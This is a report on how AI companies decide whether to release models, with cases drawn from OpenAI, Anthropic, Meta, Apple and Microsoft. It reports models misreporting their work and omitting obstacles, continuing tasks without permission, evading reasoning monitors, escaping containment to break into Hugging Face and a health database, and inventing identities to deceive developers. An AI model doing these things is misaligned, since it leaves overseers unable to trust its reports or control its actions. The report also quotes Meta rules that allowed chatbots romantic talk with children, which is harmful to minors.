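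Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two areas. One was deception, because it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. The other was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it would continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

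Each fault makes the other more serious. If a model exceeds its instructions but reports this accurately, the user can undo the damage. If it also misreports its work, the user may not find out until much later. People have fewer chances to notice either problem when a model is designed to work for long periods without supervision.

OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Jain explained that the company wanted its models to be safe during development as well as after release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI planned to focus on making future models safer.

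Researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the decision in an interview, but the reports don't identify who made it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes it to the company. Under OpenAI's written policy, the Safety Advisory Group would have advised and Altman or his delegate would have decided, but the company hasn't said publicly whether it followed that procedure or what the group recommended.

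It is also unclear which rule, if any, the model broke. Deception is not one of the three dangerous abilities in the Preparedness Framework, but the decision could have been based on OpenAI's May 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. It could also have been based on the Critical rating OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, which required protection against harmful actions that nobody had asked for. Jain's "bar" may have been a fixed score or a judgement that senior staff made after seeing the results.

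The decision to stop the launch doesn't show how much power the researchers who tested the model had. If the model failed a test that OpenAI had agreed in advance would stop a launch, the researchers had something close to a veto. If executives read the results and were alarmed, the researchers had influence, but the executives could have ignored them. If the product managers agreed that the model was too unreliable to sell, nobody had to be overruled. No public report describes anyone at OpenAI arguing for the release.

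OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer conference. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company might have announced the model there. Some users said they would switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI still had a three-week-old flagship to sell, and it intended to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. It gave up only one version, and most of what it had spent on training remained useful. A company with an ageing product and no replacement would find the same decision much harder.

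Outside scrutiny was also unusually high that summer. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that since July, two OpenAI models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another had got into Australia's health system database. After that, releasing a model that was worse at staying within its instructions would have been hard to defend. The researchers' warning might have carried less weight a year earlier.

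### What OpenAI released next

OpenAI continued the 6.1 series. On 26 October it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra. The addendum has sections on respecting warnings and avoiding deceptive interactions with users. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, less than two months after the cancellation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's model for users' "hardest projects".

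GPT-6.2 Astra did not fully fix the problem with GPT-6 Astra. According to the main system card findings reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Leaving out an obstacle is different from lying about an action, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, but outsiders can't compare the two models without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores. The November release does show that a model can get worse at honest reporting and still pass OpenAI's review. OpenAI evidently doesn't require a new model to match its predecessor on every measure of honesty.

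Mowshowitz was sceptical about the overall result. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests may be weaker evidence of how it behaves in use. He also expected the challenge to grow as models improved, and argued that an unchanged score therefore meant falling behind. In his view, the researchers who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra secured a delay of a few weeks, during which the tests they relied on became less informative.

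### Anthropic's pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He also announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic had taken a different position three months earlier. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to continue. Both companies were preparing to go public, which gave them reason to look careful but also not to fall behind.

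Misuse filters are mainly the work of trust and safety staff, so the pause makes their progress a condition of the next launch. Unusually, someone has to show that the filters are good enough before a launch date is set, whereas in most of the other cases these staff had to persuade someone to stop a launch already scheduled. But Amodei announced the condition and presumably can lift it. Nothing in the announcement indicates that the Safeguards team could keep the pause in place if he thought the filters were ready. The pause also applies only to general release, and Anthropic has given selected customers early access to powerful models before.

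### Delays over quality

Companies also delay AI products that don't work well enough. In June 2024 Apple announced a version of its assistant Siri that could use personal information and act within apps. In March 2025 it postponed these features, saying they would take longer than it had thought. Bloomberg reported that a senior director had told the Siri team that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. It also reported that Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, had found problems when he tried them.

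Federighi later said publicly that the first version's design could not reach the quality customers expected. Apple delayed the features even though it had already advertised them, and it had to withdraw a television commercial. In January 2026, it announced that Google's Gemini models would help power a new Siri.

Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family, after presenting it in April 2025 as still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that engineers were struggling to improve it, and that staff doubted whether it was enough of an advance over earlier models to justify a release. Meta moved the planned launch from April to June, then to the autumn or later, and did not release the model that year.

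Nobody at Apple or Meta seems to have needed a veto, because the executives who could stop the launches either shared the testers' doubts or had formed their own, and releasing a weak product would have hurt the company directly. Testers have a much harder time when customers like the fault. Before the April 2025 ChatGPT update, testers also complained about quality, but user data suggested that people liked the update.

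### The reasons companies give

The table sets these cases side by side. "Not reported" means that the public accounts identify no particular person or group.

| Release | Main ground | Who objected | Who decided | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Bard, March 2023 | Inaccurate and dangerous answers | Two reviewers and other employees | Senior leaders from several departments | Launched as an experiment |
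| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Too little time to test for severe risks | Safety staff | OpenAI's leaders | Launched |
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | Too little time to test for severe risks | Internal and outside testers | Not reported | Launched |
| Grok image editing, December 2025 | Sexual images of real people, including children | X's safety teams | Not reported | Launched, then restricted |
| ChatGPT voice mode, June 2024 | Refusing forbidden content, user experience and capacity | Not reported | Not reported | Delayed about a month |
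| Apple's Siri upgrade, March 2025 | Unreliable features | Executives, including Federighi | Apple's executives | Delayed by at least a year |
| Meta's Behemoth, May 2025 | Too little improvement | Engineers and other staff | Not reported | Not released in 2025 |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Dangerous abilities | Not reported | Altman announced it | Delayed by weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Hacking ability | Not reported | Not reported | Delayed by weeks |
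| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and exceeding instructions | Researchers | Not reported | Cancelled |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, November 2026 | Weak filters against misuse | Not reported | Amodei announced it | Paused |

Of the seven launches that companies stopped or delayed, two were held back mainly because of quality and four mainly because of dangerous abilities, misuse or misaligned behaviour. The seventh, the voice mode, was held back for mixed reasons. Harm to ordinary users was not the sole reason in any of these cases, although it was a large part of the objections to Bard and Grok, which both went ahead.

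Eleven well-known cases are too few to show that companies listen to research safety staff and ignore trust and safety staff. Some of the difference could arise because some problems are easier to fix than others. If a model gives bad answers about suicide, staff can often retrain it or add a filter without delaying the launch, so the press has nothing to report. An ability to break into well-protected systems is much harder to remove without making the model worse at programming.

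Three of the four stops over safety came in the second half of 2026, after models had become capable enough to cause serious incidents. Before then, safety testers were usually arguing about harms that had not yet happened. The two delays over quality did not depend on models becoming more capable, because an assistant that fails a third of the time is a problem at any level of ability.

### Whether a company should decide alone

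Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra but called it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one making the decision. The article appeared in Transformer, a publication on AI policy.

Some of Jackson's reasons are specific to OpenAI. The company had repeatedly failed to contain its models, and it seemingly took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Outsiders had to take its word that it would fix GPT-6.1 Astra's faults without another breach. Jackson also pointed out that GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, was hardly safe. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, it had invented identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects.

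The broader argument would apply to any developer. The best model on the market is worth a great deal of money, so each company has a financial incentive to release a model it should hold back. If a careful company waits, its rivals gain customers, and the companies furthest behind have the most to gain from ignoring a warning. Jackson wanted governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they were safe enough to release.

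A reader commented under the article that only OpenAI could decide not to release the model, because OpenAI had made it. A stronger version of this argument is that the developer knows the model better than a government office would. The developer has watched the model throughout training, can see its reasoning and internal test results, and employs the people who know which scores to distrust. A government office that receives the finished model a few weeks before launch may miss problems the company's researchers would notice, or misread a test and block a safe model.

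Both sides are partly right because stopping a release and permitting one are different powers. A developer can always decline to publish its own model, and no regulator could have forced OpenAI to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson is concerned about the next model whose developer knows about a fault and wants to launch anyway. Knowing about the fault is no protection if the developer misjudges it. A regulator could use the developer's knowledge by requiring it to hand over its evidence, including dissent from its testers, while keeping the final power to refuse the launch.

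Outside authorities only began to gain the power to block releases in 2026. OpenAI told the White House voluntarily when it delayed Astra in August, an official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). According to a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, the European Union gained powers that month to inspect models due for release there, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers. A bill Lieu supported would require American companies to keep the ability to shut down or suspend their models, but it would not settle who could order them to do so.

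### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Employees are most likely to call a reporter after losing an argument. Neither an employee nor a reporter has much reason to publicise an objection that led to a quick fix, so leaks over-represent conflict. Companies are keen to announce decisions that make them look responsible, but rarely announce that they considered a delay and rejected it.

Publicly known cases can give a misleading picture of how often managers overrule objections, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose testers at several companies raise 250 serious objections in a year. Staff fix 200 of the problems before launch, managers overrule 40 objections, and 10 objections stop a release. If the public learns of 1% of the fixes, 25% of the overrulings and 80% of the stops, it will know of 2 fixes, 10 overrulings and 8 stops. Overrulings would make up half of the known cases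 but only 16% of all cases.

The error can also run the other way. If employees were afraid of losing their jobs and leaked only one overruling in 40, the public would hear of 2 fixes, 1 overruling and 8 stops. The companies would seem to listen nearly every time, even though their managers had behaved exactly as before. The number of leaks may change because employees feel more or less safe talking, or because more or fewer reporters cover the subject, even when nothing about releases has changed.

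A case covered by many articles is not necessarily well established, because the articles may share a source. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), Gangwar and Kanchwala all relied on the Wall Street Journal for their accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, drew on the New York Times, which had a statement from Jain, who had also spoken to the Journal. Much of what the public knows about the model's faults therefore comes from one senior employee speaking for the company. The Bard reports are better sourced, because two newsrooms spoke to people inside Google and Gennai responded to both.

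Companies stop some models before planning a launch. Fortune reported that a model OpenAI has neither released nor named played a key part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. The public knows the model existed because of that break-in. If a tester had persuaded OpenAI to shut it down a month earlier, there would probably have been no incident to report and no record outside the company that anyone had objected.

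## Court files and leaked documents on overruled reviews

Lawsuits and leaks have made public some of the emails, meeting notes and policies that companies wrote around the time of a launch. The people who wrote them weren't writing for the public, so outsiders can use them to check what a company said later. But an employee's email is better evidence of what that employee thought than of what an absent executive decided, and a lawyer's description of the email is an allegation.

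Two disputes are unusually well documented. At Meta, child safety staff argued with executives about romantic chatbots and lost on several points. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board to review new models, and former OpenAI insiders have described attempts to bypass it.

### The rules Meta wrote for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters revealed a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide which replies were acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* quotes a rule that let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Another rule let it tell a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece". The standards barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually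 desirable.

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved these rules.

Written standards like these also limit what a tester can do. A contractor who saw a chatbot flirt with a child would check the reply against the document and find that it was allowed. Anyone still worried would have to argue for changing a policy that senior colleagues had already approved.

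Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited content that sexualised children. He admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta declined to release the revised document.

If the passages were a mistake, several departments had missed it or let it through. In a letter to Meta, Senator Edward Markey called the inclusion of the passages "inexplicable" and again urged the company to keep minors off its chatbots. He had warned Meta in 2023 about the dangers of chatbots for minors.

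### What child safety staff objected to

Emails from 2024 give a better idea of what happened inside the company. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on its platforms. His office obtained the emails through discovery, in which one side must hand over documents to the other. They became public on 26 January 2026, and Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes them in detail.

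In early 2024, Meta released its AI companions, chatbots that play a character and keep the user company. That January, Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters under 18. He wrote that he didn't believe such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block these characters because "it sexualizes minors".

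Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", and predicted a backlash.

The table compares what staff wanted with what the documents record about the decisions. "Reportedly" means an employee was relaying the view of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

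| Issue | What staff wanted | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults creating romantic characters under 18 | Block them | Zuckerberg reportedly agreed |
| Sexually explicit talk with minors | Safety staff objected to sexual companions | Zuckerberg reportedly wanted it blocked for younger teenagers, at least |
| Romantic chatbots for users under 18 | Safety staff objected to romantic companions | Employees were working on them in March 2024 |
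| Parental controls to turn the chatbots off | Staff "pushed hard" for them | Zuckerberg reportedly rejected them |
| Limits on sexual topics for adults | A stricter proposal | Zuckerberg reportedly wanted fewer restrictions |

Staff seem to have won the argument about underage characters, at least in principle, but they lost on parental controls. The company also went on developing romantic chatbots for teenagers. A summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024 gives some of Zuckerberg's reasons. He reportedly wanted to present the policy in terms of "choice and non-censorship" and thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed".

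In its filing, the attorney general's office alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Stone replied that the state was "cherry-picking" documents, and said that even these showed Zuckerberg giving instructions to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to stop adults creating underage romantic characters. The filing did show this, but it contained no message or memo written by Zuckerberg himself, so his views are known only through other people's notes.

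But those instructions don't seem to have worked. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found overtly sexualised underage characters on Meta's platforms, and chatbots that engaged in sexual role play with users of all ages. Sinha and Davis had apparently persuaded the chief executive on one of these points a year earlier. Either the company never turned his instruction into a safeguard, or the safeguard failed.

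In the exchange about parental controls, one employee wrote that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". By citing Zuckerberg, the managers of the AI product could end the argument without him present and without answering the safety team's reasons. A safety employee who doubted that he had made the decision would have had to ask him, or find someone who could.

The emails also make Meta's explanation from August 2025 less convincing. Employees were working on romantic chatbots for teenagers in March 2024, after safety staff had objected, so those chatbots are harder to call an error. It is still plausible that nobody meant to approve the example about an eight-year-old.

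Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions in January 2026 while it prepared a new version. The removal came after months of criticism in Congress and the press, days before the emails became public and shortly before the trial. Staff had correctly warned of a backlash in 2024, but their warnings alone hadn't kept teenagers off the product.

### How the New Mexico case ended

The case went to trial on 2 February 2026. On 24 March, the jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, a total of $375 million. In May, a judge heard the state's separate claim that the platforms were a public nuisance. On 6 August, he ruled for the state and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly to treat young people's mental health problems.

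The New Mexico case was mostly about social media, and chatbots were a small part of it. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from the state's First Judicial District Court, makes no finding about the staff emails or about who overruled whom, so it does not prove that Zuckerberg rejected his safety team's advice.

Chief District Judge Bryan Biedscheid criticised Meta's defence of its chatbots. Meta had given the court a great deal of evidence that teenagers get round safety tools, but then "expressed exasperated surprise" that teenagers weren't using chatbots as intended. The judge found it "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that users would misuse the chatbots in harmful ways.

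The order requires Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate romance with a minor, which is close to what Sinha had asked for two and a half years earlier. If the order survives, a safety tester at Meta who finds a chatbot doing either can cite a court order as well as a policy, which is a much stronger position than Sinha had in 2024. The order does not give any employee the right to block a launch.

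The state had also asked for an independent child safety monitor. Biedscheid refused because the proposal was vague and would have let the monitor both set the standards and check whether Meta met them. Instead, he required Meta to report to the court twice a year.

The practical effect is still uncertain. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reported that the measures had no deadline and applied only in New Mexico. Meta said it would appeal, and Torrez told Source NM that this could take "months, if not years".

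### A chatbot that Meta held back

The same trial revealed a chatbot that Meta had decided not to release. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (February 2026) described testimony by Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness, about an internal June 2025 report on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The chatbot had failed 66.8% of the time on child sexual exploitation, 63.6% on a group of topics including violent crime and hate, and 54.8% on suicide and self-harm.

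McCoy said he wouldn't want anyone under 18 exposed to such a system. Stone replied on X that the test results were the reason Meta had not launched the product, and that this was the purpose of testing.

The state could use the scores to show how dangerous Meta's chatbots could be, while Meta could use them to show that its testers' results could stop a launch. The scores don't establish whether failing the test blocked the release automatically or an executive chose to cancel it. Because about two-thirds of the child exploitation tests ended in failure, the decision may have needed little debate.

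The public would probably never have heard about this cancelled launch if the lawsuit hadn't forced Meta to hand over the test results. Meta had tried to keep its chatbot records out of the case. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that Meta called the state's request for them "entirely infeasible" so close to trial. The state won at a hearing on 7 November 2025, less than three months before the trial began. If Meta's objection had succeeded, it could have kept out evidence that helped the company as well as evidence that hurt it.

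### Replacing human reviewers with software

Sinha and his colleagues could at least object before executives decided. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for new products and features. Previously, human reviewers usually had to approve a change before it could reach users.

Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system. The decision would list the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. NPR reported that Meta was considering automating reviews even in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

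Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". This division is reasonable if Meta can reliably tell which decisions are low-risk. Reviewers who no longer have to check hundreds of trivial changes have more time to examine serious risks, such as a chatbot that might flirt with children. A product manager would also find it harder to influence an automated check than a junior reviewer who has to keep working with them.

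However, the software would base its decision on the product team's answers. A team that didn't see romantic role play as a risk to teenagers might honestly describe its chatbot as a minor update. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that AI cannot accurately assess risks that depend on who uses a product and how. It also doubts that automation can make up for flawed policies. Software applying Meta's chatbot standards as they stood in early 2025 would have approved the passages about romance with children, as the human reviewers had.

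The change takes formal power from trust and safety staff, even if the software works well, because they can no longer stop most launches by withholding approval.

### The board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI and used its models in products such as Bing. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures the two companies had established in 2021. They had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. The review included looking for abilities the developers didn't yet know about.

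Microsoft wrote that the companies had used this process for several frontier models, including GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that Microsoft had quietly tested the model in India through Bing in 2022, without the board's clearance. Their investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test, but Microsoft went ahead.

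Microsoft's 2023 statement could still be accurate, because the board may have reviewed GPT-4 between the test and the public launch. But a reader would have assumed the review came before any member of the public used the model.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave a similar account in May 2026 when she testified in *Musk v. OpenAI*, in which Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. According to NeuronFeed, she testified that Microsoft used GPT-4 in India before the board had evaluated it. Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021, so she worked there at the time of the test, but she may not have taken part in the decision.

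The companies may have disagreed about whether a limited test counted as a release. It probably did under the wording Microsoft published in 2023, since real users were getting the model through a Microsoft product. But the rules that applied in 2022 aren't public, and an engineer could have seen the test as a way to gather evidence for a later review. Even on that reading, Microsoft reportedly acted against its partner's advice when it could have waited for the board.

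Microsoft could do this because it already had the model. OpenAI could object, but to enforce a refusal it would have needed a way to cut off Microsoft's access. A review board shared by two companies has the same problem whenever one of them can launch the model without the other's help.

TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the test as one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman briefly in November 2023. Windows Central reports that Altman attended a meeting without telling those present about the test, and that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations.

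OpenAI's directors had other reasons to doubt what they heard about the joint board. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Altman had told them the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. She could check because records existed and she thought to ask for them.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

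The next dispute was about whether a model needed the board's review. In November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. The court in *Musk v. OpenAI* heard her deposition, sworn testimony recorded before the trial. According to AInauten's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model didn't have to go through the board. She said this was false.

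The Wall Street Journal described the same conversation a year earlier and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. It reported that Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who told her he hadn't said that.

Tasha McCauley, another former director, also testified that Altman had been dishonest about the legal department's view of GPT-4 Turbo. According to Sarkari Forms, she said this happened before the model launched in India, which seems to be a confusion with the Bing test a year earlier.

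Murati and McCauley both testified under oath, and their accounts agree on the main point. Neither was neutral, since McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman and Murati briefly replaced him. In other testimony, Murati complained that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Both were also recalling conversations from more than two years before the trial, whereas the Meta emails date from the dispute itself.

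Their testimony supports the claim that Altman misdescribed the legal advice, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made that second claim while questioning David Schizer, an expert witness on how non-profit organisations should be run. Schizer said that a board couldn't accept such conduct from a chief executive, but Piedmont Exedra explains that he was assuming Molo's facts were true. A headline could easily misreport his answer as a finding that the release had skipped its review.

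The trial's outcome also doesn't settle whether Altman told Murati the truth about one model. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and KTVU's *Live updates* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so the court could reject all of them without deciding that question.

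Both sides picked the evidence that helped them. Musk's lawyers used Murati and McCauley to attack Altman's honesty. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that OpenAI played parts of both women's depositions to show its leaders believed they needed huge outside investment. OpenAI's lawyers also got Campbell to agree that its approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's xAI. That comparison may well be true, but it has no bearing on whether Microsoft waited for the board in 2022.

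### Rejected advice and missed reviews

Meta's safety staff were senior enough to take part in the argument, but they could not win it when the product's managers and the chief executive disagreed with them. They put their objections in writing, and some of their views apparently reached the chief executive, who decided against parental controls. His decision broke no published rule, because Meta's public policies did not give the head of child safety a veto. The company's safety framework also didn't cover romantic chatbots.

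The joint board had more formal authority, at least as the New Yorker and Campbell describe it, since a model was supposed to pass its review before release. The India test suggests that Microsoft didn't treat this as binding when the review was inconvenient. Murati's testimony suggests that at OpenAI, Altman thought he needed a good excuse to avoid the review. He had no need to claim that the lawyers had exempted the model if he thought he could simply ignore the board.

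At both Meta and OpenAI, people tried to end an argument by citing someone who wasn't there. Meta's AI managers cited Zuckerberg, and according to Murati, Altman cited the legal department. Murati was senior enough to check with the top lawyer herself. An evaluation engineer or child safety specialist several levels below her might have accepted the answer and dropped the objection, leaving no email to show that anyone had overruled them.

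The remedies differ too. Meta's staff would have needed a right to block or delay the companions, or an outside rule such as the one New Mexico's court later imposed. The joint board already had a right to review models, but it needed to hear about each launch in time and to choose which ones to examine. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can now make that choice in unclear cases.

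## Resignations and dismissals of safety staff

Staff who lose an argument over a release can resign, and a company can dismiss them. Outsiders often learn of these departures within days, sometimes from the person who left, whereas the emails from Meta became public only after two years and a lawsuit. But few people leave over a single launch. Most of those who have explained why they left OpenAI or Anthropic criticised the company's general priorities, so their explanations are only indirect evidence of who can stop a release.

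### Jan Leike and OpenAI's safety teams

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, just after the company released GPT-4o. The team studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Leike complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Fortune, October 2024). He also said that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had publicly promised the team a share.

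Leike didn't claim to have tried to stop the release of GPT-4o, though other safety staff complained that the company had rushed its testing. His point about computing power still matters for releases, because a team without enough of it to run an experiment has no result to show the people deciding on a launch. Executives can therefore weaken a safety team's objections without overruling them, by limiting the team's computing budget.

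Companies can also reorganise a safety team. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) described a pattern its author had seen at several technology companies. Executives favour a safety team at first, then lose interest and cut its funding. Some of its members speak out, and the company breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

A reassignment is less visible than a resignation or dismissal. An official who changes jobs inside a company keeps a salary and has little reason to complain in public, so outsiders could easily miss the loss of authority. In 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who led its work on catastrophic risks, to another job. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, reports one anonymous former senior employee's opinion that Mądry had at one point been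 "the only person in there with a safety-focused role" who had any power.

### The executive who opposed adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced what became known as "adult mode", which would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. TechSpot reported that Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, spoke out against it. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence.

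The Wall Street Journal first reported Beiermeister's dismissal in February. OpenAI had told her it was dismissing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". According to Landymore in Futurism, OpenAI said she did not leave because of any concern she had raised at the company.

The timing is consistent with retaliation, but it could be a coincidence, since a senior policy executive is likely to have opposed something in the months before any dismissal. The reports can't establish which it was because they rely on anonymous sources and two contradictory statements. They do show that a vice-president responsible for product policy could oppose a planned feature but not cancel it.

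The adult content feature didn't launch on schedule after she left. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had postponed it several times and no longer had a launch date. ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. OpenAI had said it would need a way to check users' ages and keep minors out, and the project had run into several difficulties.

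Eight months after Beiermeister lost her job, the company still hadn't released the product she opposed. Her arguments may have persuaded colleagues who stayed. It's at least as likely that checking users' ages was harder than the company expected, and that this would have delayed the launch whatever she had said.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

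Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, not on a safety team. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure on them, though he didn't dismiss it as fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

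Coxon also didn't describe any ignored warning. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His resignation is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic overrules its testers. He objected to private companies making such decisions alone. A veto over one launch wouldn't have resolved that objection, because a rival could still release a similar model.

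He gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving, which makes his sincerity easier to believe. He had worked there for four months, and he would have had to stay for six to keep any of it. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI in the same post. Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had left after years of work, presumably with their shares secured.

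### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

A few weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. In its first statement, quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust their work required.

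Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. METR published its report in late August.

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. The table draws on that letter and on their posts on X. The third column lists the reasons each of them says the company gave.

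| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the company gave | Researcher's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | Studied how well people can monitor a model's reasoning | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time |
| Wang | Co-led the programme on safety cases | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |
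| Balesni | Tested alignment; worked with other companies on keeping models easy to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He shared no intellectual property, removed sensitive details and checked with his managers |

Korbak said the company gave him its reason only verbally, with no details of what he had said to METR or when. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Balesni wrote that the company had implied he leaked intellectual property. He called the dismissals "pretextual". In a post quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), he said he believed the company had punished the dismissed researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

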